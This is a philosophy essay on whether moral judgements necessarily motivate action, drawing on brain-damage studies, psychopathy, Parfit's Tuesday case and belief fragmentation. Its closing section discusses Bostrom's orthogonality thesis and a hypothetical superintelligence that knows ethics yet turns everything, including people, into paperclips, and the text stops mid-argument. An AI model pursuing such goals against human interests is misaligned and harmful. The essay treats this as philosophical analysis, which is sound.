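Philosophers also disagree about which judgements must motivate, if only some must. Vigani's candidates are "here and now" judgements, about what a person ought to do in her actual situation. To explain why these motivate, she uses a model by the psychologist Augusto Blasi, in which people build certain moral values into their sense of who they are. Someone who sees herself as honest will feel that she must return the extra change a cashier gives her by mistake, because keeping it would mean that she isn't the person she thinks she is. Blasi calls this a judgement of responsibility, and Vigani suggests that here-and-now moral judgements are of this type.

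Blasi's model seems to leave room for the restricted claim. He says that even a judgement about a concrete situation can remain "abstract and intellectual" if the person doesn't relate it to herself. People also differ in which values they build into their sense of who they are, with some putting fairness first and others loyalty. If the meat-eater sees herself as an honest person but not particularly as someone who is kind to animals, lying would threaten that sense and ordering steak wouldn't. Vigani could reply that she then hasn't made a here-and-now judgement about the steak. But she is holding the menu and has concluded that she ought not to order it, and it's hard to see what more such a judgement would require, except the motivation itself.

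According to Wang (2023), in *In Defense of Emotion-Based Approach to Moral Motivation*, Linda Zagzebski thinks that the judgements that always motivate are those that express an emotion towards something the person is confronting, such as "that was rude" or "he is pitiful". Judgements about past or imagined events may bring only a faint copy of the emotion, and people can make judgements about duty, or about what they ought to do, with no emotion at all. So on Zagzebski's view "I ought to help" need not motivate, whereas Vigani thinks it must when it is about the present situation. The subject of a judgement could still make an indirect difference on Zagzebski's view, which resembles Kauppinen's view of intuitions. If farm animals never strike someone as pitiful, all her judgements about them may be unemotional, and so need not motivate her.

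### Aesthetic judgements

In *Aesthetic Judgements and Motivation*, Archer discusses a version of internalism about aesthetic judgements on which a rational and aesthetically competent person must have some motivation to seek out experiences like those she judges good and avoid experiences like those she judges bad. He shows the appeal of internalism with two puzzling examples. Alex says that Wagner's *Ring* cycle has great aesthetic value, but whenever a Wagner opera is on in his town he goes to see a Hollywood blockbuster instead. Rowena says that mayonnaise tastes bad but regularly puts it on her chips.

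Caj Strandberg, who also worked on the surveys about Anna, finds this less plausible than internalism about morality, because people can recognise that a work of art is good but be tired of the sensation it gives them. That would explain why Alex skips the opera, but not why someone who has just said she ought to give to famine relief sends the collector away. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong objects that he could judge a painting creative without wanting to see it, and that this would need no explanation. Archer develops a third objection from remarks by Matthew Kieran. A woman who loves horror films gradually learns to enjoy slow realist cinema and loses her taste for horror, but she still thinks horror films are very good.

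Archer replies that the same objections apply to morality, as long as we compare judgements that something is *good* in both cases. People can lack motivation to do what they judge morally good without seeming irrational. A woman who has helped at a soup kitchen for ten years might be so tired of it that she has no motivation to continue, though she still thinks it a good thing to do. Someone can judge that helping to clear landmines would be courageous and feel no inclination to volunteer. A war hero who has spent years developing his courage may be unsuited to charity work and not at all drawn to it, while thinking well of those who do it.

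An internalist might say that people who don't act on a moral judgement still have some motivation to do so, which other motives outweigh. Archer responds with the example of John, who has set aside five pounds for charity. John thinks there is some moral reason to give it to a donkey sanctuary and a much stronger reason to give it to starving children, although neither gift is morally required. Archer thinks John could have no motivation at all to give to the donkeys without being irrational. Even if John would give them the money if the children's charity closed, this wouldn't show that he was already motivated to help them, because he might have begun to want to only when the better option disappeared.

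Archer keeps a necessary connection between motivation and a rational person's judgement about what she has most reason to do, all things considered. Moral and aesthetic reasons both contribute to that judgement. A rational painter who thinks that a certain brushstroke would be the most beautiful one available, and sees no reason against it, must be motivated to make it. A moral judgement about how to act must likewise motivate her unless she thinks that reasons at least as strong oppose it. According to Archer, the connection seems tighter in morality only because moral reasons usually outweigh aesthetic ones and because more of our moral judgements than of our aesthetic ones are about our own actions. Most people, for example, would save a guard from a burning museum before they saved a Rembrandt.

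If Archer is right, moral judgements have no special connection to motivation just because they are about morality. This counts against the claim that moral judgements must motivate but aesthetic ones needn't. But it also means that someone can judge an act wrong and have no motivation to avoid it, provided she thinks she has better reasons to do it. Perhaps the meat-eater thinks that eating steak is morally wrong but that a good dinner matters more. Archer's principle would then allow her indifference, but not if the vegetarian dish is just as tasty and costs the same, because she then has no reason to prefer the steak. If she still has no motivation to choose the vegetarian dish, she is as much of a problem for Archer as for other internalists.

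But Archer may not have fully removed the difference between the two subjects. Suppose a musician decides that she has most reason to break a promise so that she can go to an important audition. Most people would expect her to feel at least a little reluctant. If she decides that repainting her ugly kitchen is too expensive, nobody would find it odd if she never thought about the colour again.

### Prudence and etiquette

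Prudential judgements, which are about a person's own long-term interests, show a similar pattern to moral ones. Someone can think that learning a foreign language would be good for him and have no inclination to start, much as the tired volunteer thinks well of the soup kitchen. But a man who says that he really ought to see a doctor about his chest pains, and is not moved at all, seems at least as puzzling as someone indifferent to a promise. Judgements about etiquette are different. Faraci and McPherson think that nobody would be surprised if Michael Smith judged that giving to the collector was good manners but had no motivation to give.

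The boundary of morality is also hard to draw. Jasser (2017), in *Motivational Internalism and Normativity*, asks whether wasting one's talents is a moral or a prudential failure, and whether disrespect for the dead is only bad manners. She knows of no theory that sorts such cases convincingly. Like Archer, she would therefore apply internalism to judgements about what a person ought to do all things considered, whichever norms those judgements rest on. She bases this conclusion partly on two clinical conditions that philosophers had discussed mainly as evidence about moral judgement.

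### Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex

One of the best-documented patients is a man known as EVR. He was happily married, with two children, and a leader in his community until surgeons removed a large tumour from the front of his brain. The damage included the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. His reasoning abilities remained intact, but according to Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, his personality changed profoundly and he lost his respect for social conventions. Jasser reports that he couldn't hold a job, needed two hours to get ready for work and sometimes spent the whole day shaving and washing his hair.

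Patients like EVR can usually say what people should do in a given situation, but Damasio, Tranel and Damasio (1990), in *Individuals with sociopathic behavior caused by frontal damage fail to respond autonomically*, found that such patients had abnormal bodily responses to social stimuli, though normal ones to a loud noise. Researchers often measure these responses by skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly.

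A card game shows a similar problem with choices that affect only the player. Players choose cards from four decks. Two decks offer large rewards but even larger penalties, so anyone who keeps choosing them loses money overall. The other two offer smaller rewards and much smaller penalties. *Impaired social response reversal* (2000) describes how healthy players learn to prefer the second pair, and how their skin conductance rises before they take a card from a bad deck. Patients with ventromedial damage keep choosing the bad decks. *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes Following Damage to Prefrontal Cortex* (1996) compared the skin responses of 7 patients with those of 12 other people. It notes that such patients may even realise what their actions will lead to but fail to act accordingly.

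### Do the patients refute internalism?

Adina Roskies (2003) argues in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* that the internalist claim is either too weak to be interesting or strong enough that some patients with brain damage are counterexamples to it. Patients injured as adults had already learned moral concepts, and they still sincerely answer moral questions much as other people do, but Roskies holds that they are not motivated to act on their answers.

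Her explanation is that people need this part of the brain to acquire moral concepts but not to keep or use them. It also connects moral thinking with the systems for emotion and motivation, and the injury cuts that connection. She compares the patients to people with damage to the hippocampus, who can't form new memories of certain kinds but keep their old ones. Nobody doubts that such a person believes what he remembers from before the injury. Damage in infancy, by contrast, seems to prevent people from learning moral concepts in the first place.

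Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine defend internalism with three replies, which Roskies (2006) lists in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*. The patients might lack moral concepts, they might use moral words only in Hare's inverted-commas sense, or they might be motivated after all. The first two replies are hard to reconcile with the patients' histories. EVR presumably had moral opinions of his own before his operation. Anyone who says that he now only repeats other people's opinions has to explain how a brain injury could cause that change and leave his answers much the same.

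The third reply has better evidence. In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024) tested 25 patients with ventromedial damage, 15 with brain damage elsewhere and 40 people with no brain damage. On each trial, participants could rest for a small reward or squeeze a handle for a larger one, and on half of the trials the money went to an anonymous person. The ventromedial patients earned 27 per cent less for that person than the healthy participants did, and 24 per cent less than the other patients. Once the ventromedial patients had decided to work, they squeezed hard enough 87 per cent of the time when the other person would benefit and 95 per cent when they would benefit themselves. For healthy participants, both figures were about 97 per cent.

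So these patients were less willing to help, but they chose to help on some trials and usually succeeded. Scheffer and colleagues also found that patients were no more likely than other participants to avoid thinking about other people's feelings. In one task, participants about to see a photograph of a refugee child chose whether to focus on the child's feelings or describe the child's appearance. The 13 patients with ventromedial damage chose feelings 47 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for patients with other brain damage and 37 per cent for healthy people. In a second task, all three groups chose to focus on another person's reaction to a picture rather than their own only about a third of the time. The sample was too small to detect modest differences, and choosing what to focus on takes far less effort than helping someone. Still, both studies suggest that the patients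 have some concern for others, though neither shows that this concern came from a moral judgement, which is what internalists would need.

Yang, a philosopher at Xiamen University, doubts that skin conductance measures motivation. The objection seems fair, because someone can be motivated to hold a door open for a stranger without sweating more than usual. If Yang is right, the main evidence that the patients lack moral motivation is their bad conduct, but we would also expect bad conduct from people whose moral motivation is present but weak.

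Michael Cholbi accepts that the patients understand moral concepts and aren't motivated, but argues that they may not have the moral beliefs they express. He gives three arguments:

- Reasoning well about morality requires only conditional beliefs, such as "if enslaving people is wrong, so is selling them". Roskies answers that a patient who believed only this couldn't say whether selling people *is* wrong, and patients can answer such questions.
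- People who believe something characteristically act on it, and the patients don't. Roskies replies that if "characteristically" means "always", Cholbi has assumed internalism, and if it means "usually", the patients may be exceptions.
- The patients are bad at working out what other people believe, so their reports of their own beliefs may be unreliable. But Roskies notes that they pass ordinary tests of whether they understand that others can have false beliefs. The test they fail involves social blunders and also requires an understanding of emotions.

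Roskies has the stronger argument in this exchange, but her claim that patients give normal answers needs some qualification. Lockwood and colleagues mention research that links the damage to unusually utilitarian choices in moral dilemmas and to impaired judgements about harmful intentions. For example, patients may call a failed murder attempt permissible because nobody was hurt.

A more serious problem for her argument is that the tests mostly cover judgements about what a person in a story should do, a kind that internalists already exclude from their claim. Jasser lists difficulty in applying abstract moral claims to oneself among the typical effects of the damage, and has seen no study in which patients say what they themselves ought to do. A patient might agree that people should keep their promises but never conclude "I ought to go" as the evening approaches. Or he might reach that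 conclusion with much less conviction than other people do, and so be less motivated by it. To refute the strongest forms of internalism, researchers would have to find patients who make such judgements about themselves at the time of acting and aren't moved by them.

### Psychopathy

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include shallow emotions, impulsiveness and a lack of empathy and remorse. Psychopaths can often say which of their actions were wrong, so they look like real amoralists. But it is disputed whether they ever make ordinary moral judgements, whereas EVR had an ordinary moral life before his injury.

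The best-known evidence comes from a test by James Blair, which Jasser describes. Blair told violent offenders, some of them psychopaths, eight stories about children. In four, a child hurt someone or broke something, and in the other four a child broke a convention (for instance, a child talked in class or a boy wore a skirt). The offenders who weren't psychopaths generally treated harm and damage as more serious than breaches of convention, and as wrong whatever the rules were. Even children just over three years old tend to make this distinction. The psychopaths treated all the acts as equally serious and impermissible.

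*Are Psychopaths Responsible?* goes further and argues that psychopaths in effect use moral words in inverted commas, since they can state moral rules but don't appreciate them. Blair's result gives this only limited support, because researchers dispute how well the test measures moral understanding, and a prisoner might call everything seriously wrong to make a good impression. Another view is that psychopaths' capacity for moral judgement is impaired but not absent, which would make them poor evidence for either side.

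Faraci and McPherson doubt that psychopaths threaten internalism about what a person ought to do overall, even if psychopaths make genuine moral judgements. Psychopaths seem indifferent to morality, and they may not think that they ought, overall, to be moral. If so, they would be evidence against the idea that people always ought, overall, to do what morality requires.

That defence is harder to maintain if psychopaths also ignore their own interests. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley wrote about a patient he called Chester, who kept behaving in ways that got him confined, although he particularly disliked confinement. In a version of the card game in which the odds gradually worsen, other players stop, but psychopaths play to the end even as they lose their winnings. If Chester judges that he ought to behave differently, all things considered, and has no motivation to do so, he is a counterexample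 even to internalism about overall judgements.

Jasser thinks he probably never reaches this conclusion. In her view, both psychopaths and ventromedial patients suffer from "anormativity", a failure to recognise norms of any kind as binding on them. She points out that psychopaths are careless even about consistency. For example, one prisoner said he had never committed a violent offence but had once had to kill someone. On this interpretation, neither group is a counterexample to internalism, because their judgements are defective too. But some of her evidence is just that they take foolish risks and don't look after themselves. An externalist would say that people behave this way when sound judgements fail to move them, so Jasser needs signs of defective judgement that don't depend on conduct. Contradictions like the prisoner's are the right sort of evidence, but they come from psychopaths,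 and she knows of no comparable studies of patients with ventromedial damage.

### One link or several

There are at least three explanations of why moral and prudential failures occur together. Jasser blames people's judgements. Gary Watson, whom she cites, blames an inability to value anything, which would leave people with only their present impulses. Third, separate links may connect moral and prudential judgements to motivation, and one injury may damage both links because they run through neighbouring parts of the brain. This third explanation can't fully account for psychopathy, which doesn't start with an injury, but a developmental problem could also affect several links at once.

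It would be evidence for separate links if one patient's moral judgements had stopped motivating her while her prudential ones still did, and another patient had the opposite problem. The handle-squeezing study comes closest to finding this. Patients with ventromedial damage worked less than others when someone else would benefit, but the amount they earned for themselves did not differ significantly. Among all the patients, those with damage towards the middle of the region tended to be less willing to help the other person relative to themselves. Among those with ventromedial damage, patients with injuries further to the side tended to be relatively more willing. Different parts of the region therefore seem to affect helping differently.

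However, this separates working for oneself from working for others, which isn't the same as separating prudence from morality. Squeezing a handle for money requires only that a person want the money. Prudence often means giving up something attractive now for a later benefit, as in the card game, where patients with this kind of damage do badly. Someone could therefore work normally for her own immediate reward even if none of her judgements about what she ought to do influenced her any more. Lockwood and colleagues also didn't ask participants whether they thought they ought to help.

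The clinical evidence doesn't yet show whether there is one link or several, and none of these people has a problem as narrow as the meat-eater's. EVR's failures ranged from how he treated other people to getting dressed for work. The meat-eater's other judgements guide her well, including some of her other moral ones, so even separate links for morality and prudence wouldn't explain her case. Explaining it would take either a link that could fail for animals and still work for promises, or a motive, such as concern for particular people, that her judgements about animals don't engage.

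## Whether the connection can be confined to some goals or kinds of action

When the meat-eater votes, she acts on the same judgement she ignores at dinner. The judgement is about the same animals both times, so its subject alone can't explain why she acts on it only when voting. Her goal differs (a better law or a pleasant evening), and so does her action (marking a ballot or ordering food).

### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

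The best-known example of a concern with an exception is Derek Parfit's man with Future-Tuesday Indifference. He cares equally about every part of his future except Tuesdays. He would rather have agony next Tuesday than the mildest pain on Wednesday, although when Tuesday comes he minds the agony as much as anyone would. He knows that the pain will be real and his own, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar, so his indifference doesn't come from a factual mistake.

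This description covers what the man cares about but not what he judges, so it fits two different people. The first thinks that pain on a future Tuesday is unimportant. His judgement has a strange exception in it, and his motivation has the same one. The second thinks that agony on Tuesday would be as bad as agony on any other day and concludes that he ought to avoid it, but he feels no inclination to do so when he books his operation. Only the second man is a problem for the unrestricted claim.

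Parfit calls the man's pattern of concern irrational. The man prefers the agony simply because it will be on a Tuesday, which is no reason to prefer it. *examples of irrational desires* (2007) explains the verdict by saying the preference is arbitrary and fails to treat like cases alike. It also mentions Parfit's Within-a-Mile Altruist, who cares about other people only if they are within a mile of him.

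Parfit's verdict doesn't show that the unmoved planner is impossible, because irrational people can exist. A conditional internalist could accept him as irrational. But the planner may be rational about the other six days, so the condition would have to be that he is rational *about Tuesdays*, and that might mean only "moved by his judgement about Tuesdays". Parfit's complaint helps avoid this problem, because we can see that the planner treats like cases differently without our first having to decide that motivation must follow judgement.

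Parfit's man needn't be stupid either. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses him to distinguish rationality from intelligence, which Bostrom takes to be skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. The man could be excellent at all of these, but whether putting off his agonies until Tuesdays is good planning depends on his goals. It would be very bad planning if he wanted to suffer as little as possible over his whole life.

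Sharon Street has defended Future-Tuesday Indifference, the attitude of an imagined man who doesn't care about his own suffering on future Tuesdays. According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), which criticises her argument, she considers two versions of the case. In one, the man's preferences change at midnight, so he spends most of the week plotting against the person he will be on Tuesday, who then tries to undo the plot, almost as if someone else took over his body once a week.

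Alternatively, he might not mind Tuesday pain even on Tuesdays, like the man Street calls Indy. Because of some odd evolutionary history, Indy becomes detached from pain every Tuesday, as a Buddhist monk might detach himself from the pain of hot coals. Indy is very strange, but once we imagine him in detail, it is no longer obvious that he is making a mistake, because he won't suffer on Tuesdays in the ordinary way.

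The critic replies that Indy isn't really indifferent to Tuesdays as such. Locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain. Suppose he must choose between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday in a machine that prevents him from detaching himself from the pain. If he chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he chooses Tuesday, he looks as irrational as Parfit said.

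That seems right, and it shows why Indy's case can't help us assess the unrestricted claim. Indy has good grounds for judging that his Tuesday pains are less bad than others, and he plans accordingly. Street makes him seem sane by giving him a judgement that fits his indifference. The unmoved planner has no such judgement, since he expects the pain to be as bad as any other and thinks he ought to avoid it. Street's defence, as her critic presents it, therefore doesn't make the unmoved planner look more reasonable.

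### Beliefs that guide one task but not another

Philosophers of belief have a model that might explain how someone's judgement could guide her in one situation and not in another.

David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true. In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan (2021) imagines how Lewis might have behaved. Asked on Nassau Street which way is north, he points across the street. Asked on the train, he points along the tracks. He never acts as though all three beliefs were true together. He has two maps in his head, each consistent in itself, and uses one on the street and the other on the train.

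A fragmented person's beliefs aren't "always on", in Egan's phrase, and different bodies of information guide different parts of what she does. Egan describes a friend who, when a power cut turned off his television, went upstairs to check his email on a computer that needed the same electricity. The friend knew how computers worked, but he didn't use that knowledge when he decided to go upstairs.

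Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, represent such people with an "access table", which lists the situations a person might face and the information available to her in each. Their example is Jack, whose neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks Jack how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he says at once that she's the person in 23-H. If someone asks him who lives in 23-H, he can't answer. We can't predict both responses just by saying that he believes she lives there or that he doesn't.

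Some of the examples depend on the kind of action and not on where the person is. Egan borrows one from Robert Stalnaker, about a chess player who plays brilliantly but gives sincere and terrible advice, sometimes while playing. Elga and Rayo discuss a real patient with brain damage who couldn't say how a slot was tilted, or hold up a card at the same angle, but could easily post the card through the slot. They also point out that competent cyclists usually begin a right turn by steering left, though most of them say they do the opposite.

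### From beliefs to value judgements

An access table for the meat-eater might look like this:

| What she is doing | What is available to her |
|---|---|
| Voting on an animal welfare law | Eating meat is wrong, and animals on farms suffer |
| Answering a question about ethics | Eating meat is wrong |
| Ordering dinner | Nothing about whether eating meat is wrong |

On this account, her judgement is unavailable when she orders at the restaurant. She hasn't changed her mind since leaving the polling station, and she isn't lying in either place.

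But Egan, like Elga and Rayo, developed these models for information, mostly plain facts such as names, faces and street plans. No one has tested whether value judgements fragment in the same way. Psychologists don't have a settled theory even for beliefs, which are the simpler case. *Understanding Belief Behavior Correspondence Beliefs and Belief to Behavior Inferences* (2025) argues that earlier psychological theories haven't explained when a particular belief influences behaviour.

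Another difficulty is that Elga and Rayo predict what a person will do from both the information available to her and her desires, which they take as given. So even if "eating meat is wrong" were available to her at dinner, their model wouldn't predict that she avoids the steak unless she also wanted to avoid doing wrong. An externalist would accept that. But if a value judgement is a desire-like state, as non-cognitivists think, we would need a model in which desires are fragmented too, and Egan sets desires aside as "a different can of worms".

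Fragmentation also threatens the unrestricted claim only if a judgement that someone has stored but can't retrieve still counts as hers. It seems natural to count it, since people don't stop thinking that eating meat is wrong whenever they think about something else. An internalist could reply that the claim covers only judgements a person is making at the time. That is reasonable, but it means that someone's judgement that eating meat is wrong could go for years without influencing what she eats.

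The meat-eater as originally described is harder to explain, because she concludes in the restaurant that she ought not to order the steak. Her judgement is then available for thinking and talking, so the table would need separate rows for "thinking about what to order" and "ordering". The chess player's case shows that a split between talking and doing is possible. But Egan warns, as do Elga and Rayo, that if we divide situations too finely, the table will list what the person does without explaining it. A row that marks her judgement as unavailable only for ordering steak would have this problem.

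Egan argues that fragmentation can be useful when people form beliefs unreliably, because a bad belief does less harm if it guides only a few actions. He imagines a philosophy student who becomes convinced that nobody has a reason to do anything. She might sensibly argue for this in the seminar and ignore it when she plays billiards afterwards. Perhaps the meat-eater has similar doubts about a clever argument for vegetarianism. But then it would be odd for her to act on it by voting to restrict what other people can do, and ignore it when she chooses her own dinner.

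### Professed values and automatic responses

Schwitzgebel doubts that cases like these always have a clear answer. His main example in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* is Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet black students never look bright to her on the first day of class, and she is more surprised when one of them says something insightful than when other students do. Schwitzgebel thinks she is in between believing in racial equality and not believing in it, like a computer that is stable except when it has just run a print job.

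He also gives an example about values from his own life. He says that he values family over work, and on reflection being a good father seems vastly more important to him than writing a few more essays. But he goes to work early, comes home late, thinks about philosophy on family holidays, and is more elated by his own rising prestige than by his son's successes at school. When he asks whether he really believes that family is more important, he answers "kind of".

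That is a sensible view of belief, but it doesn't settle the dispute about motivation. Schwitzgebel distinguishes belief, which he takes to be a broad set of tendencies to act, think and feel, from the judgement a person makes when she considers a question. He says that someone can make a completely sincere and unhesitating judgement without coming to have the other tendencies that belief involves. Internalism is about the judgement. If internalists instead meant belief in his broad sense, their claim would be true by definition, as it is for thick belief.

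Rowbottom offers a different explanation in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, which defends the view that a person's confidence can change a great deal with context, so someone might sincerely say that death isn't bad and still tremble when it is close. If the meat-eater's confidence that eating meat is wrong collapses whenever she sits down in a restaurant, her motivation follows her judgement after all. Schwitzgebel objects that Juliet can have a racist reaction while judging that the races are equal. For the same reason, Rowbottom's view can't explain someone who orders steak while still confident that she shouldn't.

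Gendler (2007), in *Alief and Belief*, thinks that we need another kind of mental state, which she calls alief, to explain some of our reactions. Visitors to a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon believe that it will hold them, or they wouldn't step onto it, but some are still terrified. Experimental subjects hesitate to eat good fudge shaped like dog faeces. An alief is a cluster of linked associations, typically an appearance, a feeling and a readiness to act, that something in the person's surroundings or thoughts can set off automatically.

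An alief could contribute to the meat-eater's choice. The smell of steak might make her hungry and prompt her usual order before she has considered anything. But most of Gendler's examples involve conflict. The nervous visitor's belief draws her forwards while her alief draws her back, and we can see both in the way she clutches the rail. Someone who orders steak without reluctance shows no such conflict. If an alief had overridden her judgement, we would expect some sign of it, and if the alief stopped the judgement from coming to mind, the explanation is again a failure of retrieval.

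Schwitzgebel also thinks Gendler separates automatic and reasoned responses too sharply. Habits respond to evidence, as when a driver who parks in a new place starts walking in the right direction without thinking. And people's considered opinions often don't change in response to evidence. So even if the meat-eater orders out of habit, we can still ask why her judgement hasn't changed the habit after hundreds of dinners.

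### A judgement that guides only speech

Suppose another woman's judgement about meat influences only what she says, never how she votes, shops or eats. If someone asks her whether eating meat is wrong, she says yes and gives good arguments.

A person's judgement about eating meat still influences her actions if it affects what she says, because saying something is an action. A judgement influences any behaviour, including speech, if changing only the judgement would change the behaviour. If she came to think that eating meat was fine, she would say so, so her judgement influences her speech.

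A liar or an actor could say the same words as the woman, but their words wouldn't come from a judgement about meat, as hers do. Changing an actor's mind about meat doesn't change his lines, and a politician who wants the vegetarian vote will go on saying whatever wins it, even if his own view of meat changes.

Her judgement's influence on what she says is still the wrong kind for internalism, which claims that judging an action wrong brings some motivation *to avoid it*. An inclination to say "I ought not to eat this" isn't an inclination not to eat it. She would answer just as readily if someone asked her for the capital of France. In both cases she needs only a willingness to say what she thinks, and nobody would conclude that her belief about Paris motivates her to do anything about Paris.

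Some speech is different, though. If she spends her evenings trying to persuade strangers to give up meat, unasked and with nothing to gain, she is acting to reduce how much meat people eat. That looks like motivation of the right kind, and the gap is then between her efforts to change what other people eat and what she eats herself. To distinguish her from someone who merely answers questions, we can check whether she ever raises the subject herself and whether she cares if her listeners change their diets.

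Philosophers disagree about whether the woman who only answers questions believes what she says. In *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Marley-Payne opposes the view that when a person's speech and conscious judgement conflict with her other behaviour, the speech and judgement reflect what she believes. On that view, the woman believes that eating meat is wrong but isn't moved by the belief. *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* defends a "pragmatist" view on which belief also requires certain behaviour. By that standard, she either lacks the belief or is in a muddled state between having it and lacking it.

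### Values as patterns in conduct

The strongest argument against confining the connection starts from how we find out what people value. We consider what they say and do as a whole, and attribute to them the beliefs and values that make the best sense of it. A single sentence or purchase isn't enough, because someone who buys lentils might care about animals, her health or saving money.

Schwitzgebel names Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett as philosophers who think that belief itself works like this. On their view, known as interpretationism, to believe something is to show a pattern of behaviour that we can usefully make sense of by attributing that belief. If we say the same about values, the argument goes roughly like this:

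1. A person has a value only if attributing it to her helps to make sense of her conduct as a whole.
2. A value that didn't influence her conduct wouldn't help to make sense of it.
3. So nobody can have a value that is disconnected from her conduct.

This is a good argument against total disconnection. If someone's supposed concern for animals never helped to explain anything she did, said or felt, there would be no point in saying that she had it.

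Local gaps are still possible, because a pattern can have exceptions. Schwitzgebel points out, as Dennett himself emphasises, that a person's behaviour can match a pattern to a greater or lesser degree. We can recognise the meat-eater's dinners as a gap only because her votes and arguments show a pattern that the dinners don't fit. Elga and Rayo suggest that interpretation could determine which access table describes a person. The interpretation would have to account for as much of her behaviour as possible without dividing situations so finely that the result was no longer systematic.

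The argument does limit how many gaps there can be. If a woman's concern for animals influenced her in only one situation out of a hundred, it would make more sense to attribute something narrower to her, such as a fondness for her own dog. There needn't be an exact threshold. Egan asks a similar question about belief: how fragmented can a mind be before we should say that there are two agents in one body, or no lasting agent? Street's man whose preferences change every Tuesday may already be close to that point.

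An interpreter might also deny that there is any gap between the meat-eater's values and her actions. If she always helps animals when she votes and never when she eats, perhaps she values humane *laws* and acts on that value whenever it is relevant. This fits all her actions but not her words. She says that eating meat is wrong, agrees that this applies to her own steak, and accepts the charge of inconsistency when a friend makes it. An interpretation has to explain this too, and it may do better by attributing the broader judgement to her and allowing that she doesn't act on it when she eats.

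Externalists can also reply that the argument is about what a person *values*, and that someone might judge something good without valuing it. The way a person reasons and talks could make sense of her judgement without any desire. The woman whose judgement guides only her speech fits this description, since her answers are consistent and she can defend them. Internalists would need another argument to show that this isn't enough for a real judgement, and interpretationism doesn't seem to supply one.

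### Four explanations of an apparent gap

When a judgement seems to guide someone in one place and not in another, there are at least four explanations to rule out before we call it a real gap:

- **Local content.** She doesn't make the judgement we thought she made. Perhaps she thinks that factory farming should be illegal but that there is nothing wrong with ordering a steak while it isn't.
- **Outweighed.** Her judgement gives her some motivation to avoid the steak, but she wants the steak more.
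- **Not retrieved.** She holds the judgement, but it isn't available to her when she orders.
- **Not sincerely held.** Her words and votes come from something else, such as a wish to fit in with her friends, or she stops making the judgement when she sits down to eat.

The unrestricted claim is compatible with all of these except, arguably, a failure of retrieval.

Gendler reasons in much the same way about the glass walkway. Before introducing alief, she considers whether the frightened visitors are deceiving others, deceiving themselves, unsure whether the glass is safe or forgetting that it is, and argues that none of these explanations fits. She can do this by reflection alone because the cases are so familiar, but we would have to investigate the meat-eater's case to find out whether such explanations fit.

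Suppose a restaurant offers her the same choice as before, between steak and an equally good vegetarian dish at the same price, on many evenings. She orders privately on a screen after answering one short question. On half the evenings the question is about whether eating meat is wrong, and on the other half it is about something unrelated. If her judgement has no influence, she should pick each dish about half the time.

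| Vegetarian orders after an unrelated question | Vegetarian orders after the question about meat | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all | Nearly all | Taste or price outweighs her judgement on ordinary menus |
| About half | Nearly all | She doesn't usually retrieve her judgement when she orders |
| About half | About half | Local content, insincerity or a real gap |

Doubt wouldn't explain her behaviour either. The two dishes cost the same and she likes them equally, so even 30 per cent confidence that eating meat is wrong should be enough to decide between them. The second row is less conclusive than it looks, because answering the question might make her want to be consistent, which is a different motive from the judgement itself. It would be better evidence of a failed retrieval if she reacted as people do when they have forgotten something obvious. Egan's friend, for example,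 might well slap his forehead when the computer doesn't turn on.

If she ends up in the last row, we can ask her whether it is wrong for *her* to order *this* steak. Someone whose judgement is only about farming laws will say no. If she says yes, we can check whether she gives the same answer when she has nothing to gain from it, and whether she supports animals when nobody can see her, as in a secret ballot or an anonymous donation. Someone who only wants her friends' approval has no reason to do either. We can also ask her again while she is eating, in case she holds this opinion only outside restaurants.

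The imagined meat-eater passes all of these tests, but only because the example is set up that way. Real people who condemn eating meat but still do it, such as the ethics professors in Schwitzgebel and Rust's survey, might fit any row of the table.

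## Whether knowledge of morality would force a superintelligent agent to act morally

Someone who eats meat despite judging it wrong may still act on most of her other moral judgements. Philosophers who write about artificial intelligence have imagined a far more extreme case, in which a machine answers questions about ethics better than any person but acts on none of its answers.

### The paperclip maximiser

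Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent could in principle combine more or less any level of intelligence with more or less any final goal. A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and intelligence again means skill at prediction and planning.

The usual example is the paperclip maximiser, a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. A superintelligence is an agent that far exceeds human abilities in virtually every domain of interest. The paperclip maximiser would turn everything within reach into paperclips, including people, because our bodies contain matter it could use. Bostrom also imagines machines that want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, or to calculate more and more digits of pi. He thinks it would be easier to build a machine with such a goal than one with human values.

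Some people will feel that such a machine can't really be intelligent. Danaher (2014) points out in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* that a philosopher might call someone irrational for wanting above all to count every blade of grass in the world. An economist would ask only whether her preferences are consistent and whether she acts on them. Bostrom's usage is closer to the economist's.

The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also limited to which agents are possible. It doesn't imply that anyone is likely to build a paperclip maximiser, though Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong has described ways to construct agents with arbitrary goals.

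The thesis also allows that the machine could be good at ethics. Dung stresses that a superintelligence might be better than anyone at working out what it ought to do and at writing ethics papers. The question is whether it could know what it ought to do and not care.

### From knowing to acting

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, examines an argument that it would have to care. It goes roughly like this:

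1. There are objective moral truths.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would learn them.
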